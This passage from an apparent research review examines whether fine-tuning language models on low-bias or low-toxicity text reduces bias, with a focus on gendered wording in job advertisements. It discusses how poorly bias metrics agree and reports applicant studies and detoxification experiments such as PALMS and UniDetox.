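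A single round of selection is fairly mild by this standard. Keeping the lowest tenth of a pool gives a divergence from the pool of $\ln 10$, or 2.3, while Gao and colleagues reached about 10 by choosing the best of 60,000 texts. They warn against comparing different methods on this scale, so this comparison is rough. The risk would be greater for a developer who repeatedly generated texts, kept the lowest-scoring ones and trained on them again.

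El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimising a measure can be merely useless or actively harmful, depending on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. For a word-list score, such a gap might occur in an advertisement that consists almost entirely of addresses, closing dates and legal boilerplate. The advertisement would score near zero however biased its one sentence about the ideal candidate was. A set of 127 texts is small enough that someone can read them all and remove such cases.

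### The circularity objection

Borchers and colleagues say that future work should check their result against independent measures of bias. The experiment might have looked successful with almost any score. If a team ranked advertisements by how often they mention parking and fine-tuned a model on the lowest 10%, the model would probably mention parking less often, but that would not show that it had become less biased.

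The best reply is that the team scored new advertisements, not the selected ones, and that the model trained on the most biased 10% scored higher. If the selected advertisements had scored low by pure luck, the effect would mostly have disappeared in new text. A general effect of fine-tuning on real advertisements would have lowered the high-bias model's score too. Compared with the average for real advertisements, the low-bias model scored about 31% lower and the high-bias model about 29% higher, roughly as symmetric as one would expect from opposite ends of a bell curve. The score therefore picks up some stable property of advertisements that a model can learn.

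I think this reply rules out chance but not systematic error. The parking experiment would pass both tests, since a model trained on the advertisements that mention parking most would presumably mention it more. Similarly, if low-scoring advertisements are mostly dry and high-scoring ones mostly effusive, the two models will move in opposite directions even if neither model's bias towards men has changed.

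An older experiment shows that raising or lowering a bias score does not guarantee that bias in applications changes with it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. A standard test called WEAT scores their bias by checking, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. The researchers made some embeddings less biased and others more biased, then used them to build hundreds of systems, in English or Spanish, that either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech.

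If WEAT were a good guide, systems built on embeddings with worse scores should have treated groups less equally. For pronouns, the link was moderate with one of the two kinds of embedding and absent with the other. Hate speech showed no consistent link. In some conditions the relationship was negative. Embeddings are a much older technology than GPT-3, and WEAT measures the embeddings inside a system, whereas a word list scores the text that people would read. The result is therefore more a reason to be cautious about this form of argument than direct evidence about job advertisements.

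### How poorly bias measures agree

Different measures of bias mostly do not agree, so a fall on one is weak evidence of a fall on the others. Circularity therefore matters more than it would if they did.

Some of the disagreement in the embedding experiment arose because the two measures used words from different sources. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-analysed the experiment using words from the same source for both measures. It found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. Even with embeddings that had a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system performed clearly differently on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Measures can also agree just because they share data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited a strong correlation between two kinds of gender-bias measure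 and found that it vanished when one of them used a different dataset ($r^2$ = 0.025).

Measures that score generated text do not agree much better. In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) compared three popular metrics of this kind on ten language models and found average correlations of 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. They attribute the weak correlations to differences in the prompts' wording, their sources, the groups they mention and what counts as a biased answer. They raised the correlations to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion by rewording the prompts and keeping the combinations that agreed best. Part of that agreement may be due to chance, since they had only ten models and many combinations to choose from, which is the circularity problem again.

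In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) illustrate why bias measures diverge. They ranked five models for bias by three methods, covering the same groups each time. On nationality, a small Llama model came last on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes, but second when another language model judged its answers. In one BBQ question, the speaker has invited a British and an Iranian friend to an event and regrets bringing "the other one", who was rude. Asked who is a rude guest, the model replied that the question was not answerable. This counted as an error because BBQ's expected answer was "The British friend", although being rude at one event does not necessarily make someone a rude person.

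In the largest comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure bias often correlated weakly or even negatively with each other. A model's results on gender and race questions from the same benchmark were more alike than its results on gender questions from different benchmarks, so a test's design mattered more than the group it was about. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for new models, correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. These patterns held for models from before and after October 2024, so better models have not solved the problem.

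Even on the same prompts, a model can show different levels of bias in different settings. In *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, scores for plain text completion correlated at 0.61 with scores for step-by-step reasoning but only 0.34 with scores for agentic tasks. About 38% of the prompts that produced strong bias in the agentic tasks produced little violent content in plain completion. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of stereotypes in Nepal, likewise found that a model's stated agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted whether it would complete a sentence in line with that stereotype.

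A model can also hold a strong association without acting on it in a structured decision. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight current models to guess social status from Chilean surnames, then to assess candidates who differed only in surname for opportunities such as jobs and university places. Most of the models strongly linked certain surnames with high status, but the surnames made almost no difference to their decisions. The correlation between the strength of a model's associations and the bias in its decisions was 0.20 and not statistically significant. However, with eight models and hardly any bias in the decisions to explain, the test could easily have missed a real link.

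The word-list score may still be useful. Low correlations may partly reflect that "bias" is several different things, as Desai and colleagues point out, and a score designed for job advertisements may work better on them than a general benchmark would. But a fall in one score is only weak evidence that the others would fall too. Görge and colleagues found, for example, that fine-tuning on data with less measured bias did not consistently improve models' results on bias benchmarks.

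An independent check should therefore change more than the word list, because adding neutral words to an advertisement lowers the percentage of gendered words whichever list is used. It would be more convincing to have people rate the advertisements with salary and address lines removed, or to count gendered words per advertisement among texts of similar length. The most direct check would be to see who applies for the advertised jobs.

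## Studies of real job advertisements and applicants

Several teams have measured how people respond to the wording of job advertisements. None used text from a fine-tuned model, but they tested the assumption underlying the bias score that fewer gender-coded words mean less harm to applicants.

### The experiments behind the word lists

Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) compiled the standard lists of masculine- and feminine-coded words from earlier research on gender stereotypes. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, they used the lists to score 493 Canadian advertisements. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text in advertisements for male-dominated jobs, such as plumber, and 0.70% in those for female-dominated jobs, such as nurse. Feminine words were about equally common in both.

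To see whether gendered wording affects readers, the researchers wrote a masculine and a feminine version of an advertisement for each of six jobs. In the masculine version for a nurse, the employer was "determined" to deliver "superior" treatment. In the feminine version, it was "committed" to care that was "sympathetic" to patients' needs. Psychology students rated the advertisements online.

| Participants | What they read | What they judged | Masculine wording | Feminine wording |
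|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 students | Six advertisements | Share of women in the job and company | 43% | 49% |
| 63 women | Six advertisements | Appeal of the job, from 1 to 7 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| 33 men | Six advertisements | Appeal of the job, from 1 to 7 | 4.61 | 4.22 |
| 118 women | One advertisement, for an estate agent | Appeal of the job, from 1 to 7 | 3.86 | 4.34 |

The gap in the last row is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate for a change of a few words. Men's preference for masculine wording was not statistically significant. Women who read the masculine-worded advertisement for an estate agent expected to fit in less well, but were just as confident that they could do the job.

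The test advertisements were extreme, though. About 8.4% of the words in the masculine versions were masculine-coded, against roughly 1% in real advertisements. Gaucher and colleagues argue that someone who reads dozens of mildly masculine advertisements sees a similar number of masculine words overall, but they did not test this. The study also had no neutral advertisements, so the effect could come from removing masculine words, adding feminine ones or both. Which of these caused it matters here because Borchers and colleagues' bias score ignores feminine words. The students only rated jobs, so the researchers called for later work to measure behaviour.

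### Rewriting a live advertisement

In 2025, Joyce He and Sonia Kang published a study of behaviour that they had carried out in Toronto. *A fair hiring hack*, their summary of the work, describes how they persuaded a Canadian investment firm to change the advertisement for an entry-level job that it reposted about once a month. They replaced masculine words with neutral ones, for example "drive results" with "motivation to achieve results", and the firm's HR staff checked that the content stayed the same. Masculine words fell from 1.52% of the text to 0.6%, which in a 300-word advertisement would be a drop from four or five words to about two.

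Women's share of applicants rose by about 4% (probably percentage points) and stayed higher for the ten months the researchers tracked. More men applied too, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, which describes an earlier version of the work.

Of these studies, this one came closest to testing how a low word-list score affects applicants. The advertisement's wording was realistic and its content stayed fixed, so added detail about salary or location cannot explain the result. However, the study covered one job at one firm and had no comparison advertisement running at the same time, so other changes around January 2019 could have contributed. Kang and He also had to guess applicants' gender from their first names and could not classify 15% of the 3,503 applicants.

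They therefore ran a randomised experiment in which 790 people read either the original or the edited advertisement. Among those with experience in male-dominated industries, women who considered being a woman an important part of their identity preferred the edited version and said they were more likely to apply. Other women responded similarly to both versions. So did men on average, but those who identified less strongly as men found the edited version more appealing. A score that treats women as one group of readers would not show the difference between these two groups of women.

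In *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, Cheryan and Muragishi (2025) welcomed the live test because laboratory effects often fail to carry over to messier settings. They also said that new employees might find the neutral wording hypocritical if the workplace remained highly masculine.

### A much larger sample with a much smaller effect

Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, concluded that tweaking the language of advertisements does not matter much for gender equality. According to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*, they first analysed 296,000 US job postings and 487,000 job seekers, scoring each posting by how feminine its wording was. When the score was one standard deviation higher, the probability that a woman would inquire about the job rose by only 0.3% relative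 to a man's.

The measured effect could be small partly because random error in a wording score makes its link with behaviour look weaker than it is. But the score would have to be very noisy to make a large effect look this small.

Their second study was an experiment with a real part-time research assistant job. About 1,500 people clicked to learn more, and each saw a randomly assigned masculine, feminine or neutral description. The wording had no statistically significant effect on whether women applied. If about half the participants were women, only about 250 women saw each version, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. People looking for work there may pay less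 attention to a company's culture than people choosing a career in finance.

The Canadian and American results are compatible if wording matters mainly for male-dominated jobs whose advertisements start out quite masculine, but nobody has shown that this is the explanation.

### Randomised trials of other changes in wording

The best-designed trials with real applicants changed other features of the text. In Spanish and German, the usual word for an engineer or developer is grammatically masculine, and employers can replace it with a form that includes women.

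Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, studied all 2,535 advertisements submitted to a Latin American technology job site over seven months in 2020. The site's staff edited a random half to use gender-neutral Spanish, for example by changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera/o". Overall, the edit had no effect on the share of women among applicants. The estimated change was −0.1 percentage points, and a rise of more than about 1.3 points is unlikely.

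The effect depended on how many similar advertisements posted around the same time had also been edited. When few had been, the share of women rose by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 14.6%. Del Carpio and Fujiwara think that applicants take neutral language as a sign of a welcoming employer, and that the sign loses its meaning once every employer uses it. If gender-coded words work in the same way, a low-bias model could help the first company that adopts it but do almost nothing once its competitors adopt it too.

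In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) changed only the job title in a random half of 1,898 German job advertisements, for example from "Entwickler" (developer) to "Entwickler:in". Applications from women rose by roughly 50% for business and management jobs, but not for marketing jobs or, on average, for IT jobs. The effect across all three categories combined was not significant. Applications from men did not fall in any category, although recruiters in a separate study had expected them to.

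Removing content can also change who applies without changing the gender balance. In *Words matter*, Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024) showed 60,000 people one of two versions of advertisements for more than 600 jobs at Uber. Deleting optional and superfluous qualifications raised applications by 7%, with similar increases for men and women. But according to the trial's registration record, *Job Credentials In the Labor Market*, the shorter list attracted less skilled women and put off some highly skilled ones, a change that a count of women applicants would miss.

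### When the words describe the job

Studies of whole labour markets cover far more advertisements, but they can't easily separate the effect of a word from the effect of the job being advertised.

Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique (2025), in *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior*, studied 157,888 advertisements on an Indian job site and the 6.45 million applications they received. About 8% of the advertisements openly asked for a man or a woman. The researchers used these advertisements to learn which words predict an employer's gender preference, then scored the rest by how strongly their text suggested one. Advertisements whose text suggested a preference for women offered lower wages and attracted a larger share of women. Open requests explained 7% of the wage gap between the jobs that comparable men and women applied for, and open and implied preferences together explained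 17%.

Many of the words describe working conditions. Advertisements with male-associated words about frequent travel or unusual hours tended to offer higher pay and had fewer female applicants. Deleting "frequent travel" from an advertisement does not remove the requirement from the job, and women who would not have applied may learn about the travel only later.

In the even larger UK study, *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender*, Hu, Denier and colleagues scored 28.6 million advertisements from 2018 to 2023 on six kinds of language. They compared the scores with the share of women in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. The table gives the estimated change in that share for each one-point rise on a 100-point scale. Higher scores mean more feminine language on the first four scales and more language about equality or inclusion on the last two.

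| Kind of language | Example of a high-scoring term | Change in women's share (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender references | "she" | −0.074 | −0.142 to −0.006 |
| Psychological cues | "caring" | −0.260 | −0.505 to −0.016 |
| Work roles | "social" skills | −0.096 | −0.186 to −0.006 |
| Work and family | "parental leave" | +0.313 | +0.037 to +0.589 |
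| Equality policy | "Equal Opportunity Employer" | +0.102 | −0.001 to +0.206 |
| Inclusive culture | "supportive" | +0.072 | +0.005 to +0.138 |

The study in the second row builds on Gaucher and colleagues' vocabulary, but more feminine wording apparently reduced the share of women, the opposite of what the word lists would suggest. UMass Amherst's *In Study of DEI Language in Job Ads* therefore says that words like "caring" can deter women from applying. But the researchers observed who worked in each field, not who applied, and their estimates depend on a questionable method.

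Wording can affect who works in a field, and who works there can also affect the wording. To separate the two, Hu, Denier and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the wording but can affect the share of women only through it. Their instruments were the advertisement's word count and its square. With a single instrument and no other variables, the estimate is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, X)}$$

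where $Z$ is the word count, $X$ is the language score and $Y$ is the share of women.

Advertisement length is unlikely to meet the condition. Large employers and professional jobs may well have longer advertisements, and they may employ different proportions of women for reasons unrelated to wording. A longer advertisement can also give applicants more useful information.

The researchers analysed each kind of language separately, but the numerator in the formula is the same every time, so the sign of each estimate depends on whether longer advertisements score higher or lower on that kind of language. The squared term makes this only approximately true of the actual study, but the six p-values are similar, from 0.026 to 0.052, as one would expect if they largely reflected one relationship between length and the share of women. The table is therefore equally weak evidence that feminine words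 deter women and that family-friendly words attract them.

### How well the score predicts who applies

The word-list score is a poor proxy for applicant behaviour. Gaucher and colleagues' ratings and the Toronto rewrite make it plausible that removing masculine words helps in some male-dominated jobs, perhaps by a few percentage points. Castilla and Rho's much larger sample suggests that the typical effect is close to zero. I give more weight to the larger sample for advertisements in general, and to the Toronto result for jobs like the one the firm advertised.

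Borchers and colleagues' score is even less directly tied to applicants' behavior, because masculine-coded words are only one of its four lists and none of these experiments varied the other three separately. The low-bias model's 41.8% reduction therefore can't be converted into a number of applicants, and it may have no effect on applications.

Gaucher and colleagues warn that feminine wording might lead employers to expect warmth from applicants and to reject assertive women for lacking it. A score that does not count feminine words could therefore be low even when the wording introduces this new harm.

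### Newer models as writers and recruiters

There is little evidence about the advertisements that newer models write. In the student poster from Vienna, Yanni labelled 13.6% of GPT-4's advertisements neutral, compared with 69.4% of the human-written ones. But GPT-4's masculine words often included "analytical" and "decisions", which may just describe the work. The poster also covers only GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and has no data on applicants.

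The student thesis *Reducing Gender Bias in LinkedIn Job Ads* (2025) rewrote advertisements automatically and found that the new versions reached a more balanced audience, though only in a simulation of LinkedIn's recommendation system. Some of the rewritten phrases sounded unnatural or made no sense.

If employers use language models to match people to jobs, masculine wording in advertisements could also reduce women's opportunities without putting off any human reader. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had language models act as recruiters and rate how well jobs suited candidates. Advertisements with more assertive, masculine-coded wording led to lower scores for women. The effect size was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. When the models played job seekers, gender made almost no difference,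 so simulated applicants may not be a good substitute for real ones.

### Whether an advertisement must look human-written

None of these studies tested whether applicants prefer advertisements that look human-written. Researchers could test this directly by advertising the same job with the same pay and duties, randomly varying whether the text reads as human- or machine-written, and counting the applicants.

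The nearest evidence comes from the online labour market that offered employers AI-written drafts. *More, but Worse* (2024), an earlier version of Wiles and Horton's paper, reports that posted jobs received 5% more applications if the employer had been offered a draft, but were 18% less likely to lead to a hire. Wiles and Horton found no sign that the applicants were worse. The AI-written text evidently did not drive people away, but the offer also encouraged less committed employers to post, so the jobs posted with and without it were not quite alike.

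AI drafts may also have made it harder for applicants to tell which employers are serious about hiring. Wiles told MIT Sloan that before AI drafts, a long and detailed post usually meant the employer had spent time on it and was serious. The AI drafts were all about the same length, regardless of the employer. A model fine-tuned on real advertisements could make this problem worse, because it can add convincing detail even when the employer has given the job very little thought.

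## Experiments with hand-written and filtered training text

Outside job advertisements, most evidence on low-bias fine-tuning comes from two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers wrote a small set of good answers by hand and trained a model on them. In the other, researchers removed the toxic text from a large collection and trained a model on the rest.

### Eighty hand-written answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Their procedure, known as PALMS, had seven steps:

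1. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, terrorism and injustice.
2. For each topic they wrote down how the model should behave, drawing on US law and international human rights law. On human characteristics, for example, it should treat beauty as subjective.
3. They wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?"
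4. A professional writer answered them in 40 to 340 words each, following an outline for the ten targeted questions. The researchers checked the other answers and edited them where necessary.
5. They trained each model on the whole set twice. With four examples per step, the largest model's weights changed only about 40 times.
6. They tested the models on 40 new questions, with three answers per question from each model.
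7. They used the results on a separate set of questions to improve the training examples, and did this once.

For an ordinary-data control, they fine-tuned the same models on 100 snippets of similar length from books and Wikipedia.

Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position from step 2, without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows the average ratings for the largest model.

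| Topic | Unchanged model | Fine-tuned model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Physical and mental health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
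| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The ratings measure agreement with the researchers' chosen positions, which cover much more than bias. For instance, a cautious answer about cancer treatment scores well. Injustice and inequality is the topic closest to bias in the usual sense, and the gain there was about average.

The models improved most on a topic where the training and test questions overlapped. The training set included "What would make me more likable?" and the test included "How do I make my classmates like me?" But 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set, so the models must have learned something more general than a few answers.

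The fine-tuned models had lower average toxicity scores from the Perspective API than the unchanged models, and the control models scored in between. Some of the improvement therefore came from training on well-written text of any kind. The rest may not have come from the values in the examples, because the hand-written set and the test both used questions and answers, while the control snippets were passages of prose. The models may have become less toxic partly by learning to answer questions in an even tone. A better control would have been the same writer's answers to 80 questions with no sensitive content.

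Fine-tuning did little damage to the largest model's abilities. Its scores on 11 of 18 tests changed by less than one percentage point (Solaiman and Dennison count 12). The largest fall was in adding six-digit numbers, from 78.6% to 76.6% correct. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 79.2% to 79.5%.

The researchers also looked for stereotypes by having each model complete prompts such as "She was very" 800 times and finding the most common descriptive word. In the largest model, the top word for women changed from "Mom" to "Lady" and the top word for men from "Hero" to "Computer". The control model also produced "Lady", so the change for women may have nothing to do with values.

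Some of the new associations were also stereotypes. "Tomboy" became the top word for women in the model with 1.3 billion weights, and "Intelligence" became the top word for Jewish people in the one with 760 million. For Muslims, the smallest model's top word went from "Brotherhood" to "Terrorism". One word per group is a crude measure that could easily change by chance, so these results are weak evidence that fine-tuning caused any particular association, but they do show why testing for known stereotypes is not enough.

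### Training on the least toxic text

Filtering requires much less writing than PALMS but far more text. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues used the Perspective API to score documents from an open copy of GPT-2's training data. They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents.

The test used 100,000 sentence openings collected from the web, and the model generated 25 short continuations of each. The share of harmless openings that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. For openings that were already toxic, it fell from 88% to 59%.

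Two comparisons suggest that the choice of documents caused most of this. Training on the most toxic 2% of documents raised the share for harmless openings to 77%. The team also trained a model on a random sample of about the same size, with each document labelled toxic or non-toxic, and put the non-toxic label in front of every test prompt. This setup, which is close to a control trained on ordinary data with a request for non-toxic text added, lowered the share only to 44%.

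The same classifier chose the documents and scored the results, as in the job-advertisement experiment. Here, however, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports independent evidence from human raters, who also judged models trained on filtered text to be less toxic. The team trained 1.4-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered web text, so the results show the effect of filtering before the main training, not of fine-tuning afterwards.

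In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) applied the fine-tuning method to models with up to 530 billion weights. They also tried a cheaper source of text, having the model write 100,000 documents and then training it on the least toxic half.

The table shows toxicity and perplexity. Toxicity is the share of harmless openings for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

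| Study and model size | Training text | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, 124 million | Least toxic 2% of web documents | 48% → 23% | 18.0 → 18.6 |
| Gehman and colleagues, 124 million | Most toxic 2% | 48% → 77% | 18.0 → 18.5 |
| Gehman and colleagues, 124 million | Random documents with toxicity labels | 48% → 44% | 18.0 → 18.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion | Least toxic 2% of web documents | 51% → 33% | 10.2 → 10.4 |
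| Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion | Least toxic half of the model's own text | 51% → 26% | 10.2 → 11.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion | Comments that people had labelled non-toxic | 51% → 53% | 10.2 → 11.5 |
| Welbl and colleagues, 1.4 billion | Web text with the strictest filter, from scratch | 44% → 17% | 17.6 → 23.1 |

*Each study measured perplexity on different text, so only changes within a row are comparable. The last row converts the reported loss on Wikipedia text to perplexity.*

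Fine-tuning on filtered web documents raised perplexity slightly. Gehman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the most toxic documents raised it by almost the same amount as fine-tuning on the least toxic ones, so the increase probably comes from training on a narrow subset of text and not from the lack of toxicity. Wang and colleagues also found almost no change in average accuracy on nine tasks.

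Strict filtering before the main training worsened text prediction much more. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter left only 22% of the documents, and the resulting model had about the same perplexity as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters who read short samples of its writing still found it about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

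Training on comments that people had labelled non-toxic made the model slightly more toxic. The model may have learned the style of online arguments along with the absence of insults.

Stricter selection does not always reduce toxicity more. In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, Park and Rudzicz (2022) tested GPT-2 on 1,225 especially difficult prompts. Before fine-tuning, 38.9% of them led to toxic text. Fine-tuning on the least toxic 2% of documents reduced this to 16.5%, while fine-tuning on the least toxic 5% reduced it to 11.2%. The 5% set was slightly more toxic on average but about two and a half times as large. Only one model was trained on each set, so the difference could be partly luck, but it fits the diminishing returns of strict selection.

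### What happens to text by and about minorities

Average perplexity can change little even when a model gets much worse on particular kinds of text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested GPT-2 on pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American English and the other in English closer to that of white Americans. They also tested it on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

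Xu and colleagues compared fine-tuning on non-toxic comments with methods that steer the model while it generates text. Every method for which they measured perplexity raised it most on tweets in African-American English and tweets that mentioned minorities. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. They show the effect of fine-tuning only in a graph.

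Human judges then compared continuations from the original and altered models. Fine-tuning was the only method that did not make the text less fluent overall. But all the altered models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trained on comments and tested on tweets, which may account for part of the rise in perplexity. They had no model fine-tuned on unfiltered comments, so they could not tell how much. Welbl and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same web text, and found a similar pattern. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for the text about women. Among ethnic groups, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

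Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels used to train classifiers. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake harmless sentences in it for offensive ones. Much real abuse also mentions minority groups, so classifiers learn to treat those groups' names as signs of toxicity. A filter then removes harmless text along with the abuse, and the language model has less of that harmless text to train on.

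Selection passes this kind of systematic error on to a model. In Gehman and colleagues' prompts, the correlation between the toxicity score and the likelihood that a text was in African-American English was 0.16. If scores followed a normal distribution, keeping the least toxic 2% would lower the average likelihood by 2.42 × 0.16, or about 0.39, standard deviations. The calculation is rough, since toxicity scores are far from normally distributed and the prompts deliberately included extra toxic sentences, but it shows that even a weak correlation matters when selection is strict.

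Lowering the toxicity score further may mostly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model still produced some outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and 30% of these contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

Perplexity doesn't directly measure harm, though. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their models in both dialects, human raters found that filtering reduced toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. Speakers of African-American English might therefore get less abuse from a filtered model but also less relevant answers.

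### Newer models and other languages

Scoring millions of documents is slow, and Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, tried to replace them with a small synthetic set that works on any model. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, on hate speech to make a toxic version. They then generated text by favouring tokens with a high value of

$$s = \log P_{\text{base}} - \log P_{\text{toxic}}$$

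where the two terms are the log-probabilities under the original and toxic versions. To keep the text readable, they excluded tokens that the original model considered very unlikely. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and three larger models on the result.

As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on ordinary text from GPT-2 XL, generated without the toxic version. The table shows the results for prompts about people with disabilities, a group that the hate speech in the first step did not cover. Accuracy is measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

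| Model | Toxicity: unchanged | Plain text | UniDetox text | Accuracy: unchanged | Plain text | UniDetox text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 35% | 25% | 32.1% | 32.2% | 31.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 82% | 59% | 17% | 34.4% | 34.2% | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 53% | 40% | 27% | 39.3% | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 49% | 47% | 26% | 41.7% | 37.8% | 36.3% |

*Toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. The UniDetox columns use the higher of two learning rates.*

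Fine-tuning on ordinary text alone lowered toxicity in every model. For Falcon, the reduction was half as large as UniDetox's, so comparing UniDetox only with the unchanged model would have overstated the effect of its special text by a factor of two. For LLaMA2, ordinary text made almost no difference. The effect of ordinary text evidently depends on the model, so researchers cannot assume that a control from one experiment applies to another.

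The plain text may have helped because it was very mild. Its average toxicity score was 0.008, compared with 0.003 for the UniDetox text. A model that often continues hateful prompts with more hateful text could become less toxic by training on almost any calm prose.

UniDetox also reduced LLaMA2's margin over guessing on MMLU by about a third. Most of that loss also appeared with plain text, so it came largely from training on a weaker model's output. The variety of word pairs in LLaMA2's output fell by over 40%, so the drop in the output's perplexity, from 8.6 to 7.7 as judged by the original LLaMA2, probably reflects repetition rather than an improvement. With a lower learning rate, variety fell much less, but toxicity fell only from 49% to 45%.

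These four base models date from 2019 to 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer multilingual models, including the 8-billion-weight Aya Expanse. They fine-tuned each model on 300 polite versions of toxic sentences, all in one language, and measured toxicity in several languages. The test prompts included the toxic originals.

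Aya Expanse's average toxicity score before fine-tuning was 23 out of 100. It changed as follows:

| Language of the 300 sentences | Change in average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

Beniwal and colleagues conclude that detoxification transfers best between languages with similar scripts and a large share of the model's original training data. English does not fit that explanation well, since it shares its script with Spanish and German and is usually the best-represented language. They report a fall of 2.3 points for English in their text, but their table lists that figure for Arabic. Whatever the reason, the same number of harmless sentences made the model less toxic in some languages and more toxic in others.

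### Why low toxicity is not low bias

A sentence such as "The nurse finished her shift" would not offend a reader. Bias appears only when a model makes nearly every nurse a woman, a pattern that a classifier scoring one text at a time cannot detect. Welbl and colleagues explicitly exclude such biases from what they measure.

Toxic text need not be biased either. Someone who swears at a broken printer is not stereotyping anyone.

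A model can lower its toxicity score by becoming more biased. If it avoids mentioning Muslims, it will write fewer insults about them, but it will also fail people who want to discuss their religion. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would talk about Christianity but not Islam. Corvi and colleagues' category of erasure covers this kind of failure.

Text made to detoxify a model can also differ from ordinary text in unintended ways. Lu and colleagues ran a classifier of political leaning on their training text. It labeled 45% of the UniDetox text as left-leaning and 30% as right-leaning, compared with 51% and 23% of the plain text. They regard this as better balance, but they had not set out to change the model's politics.

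A toxicity filter would probably remove very little from job advertisements, since they rarely contain insults. It could leave every gendered word in place and might discard advertisements that explicitly welcome gay or Muslim applicants.

### How few examples are enough

Borchers and colleagues used 127 low-bias advertisements, PALMS used 80 answers, and Gehman and colleagues used about 150,000 filtered web pages. The datasets differ so much in size partly because the tasks differ. Eighty answers can show a model how to answer sensitive questions. The web pages have no common format to learn, and the model has to become less toxic in any kind of text a prompt might start.

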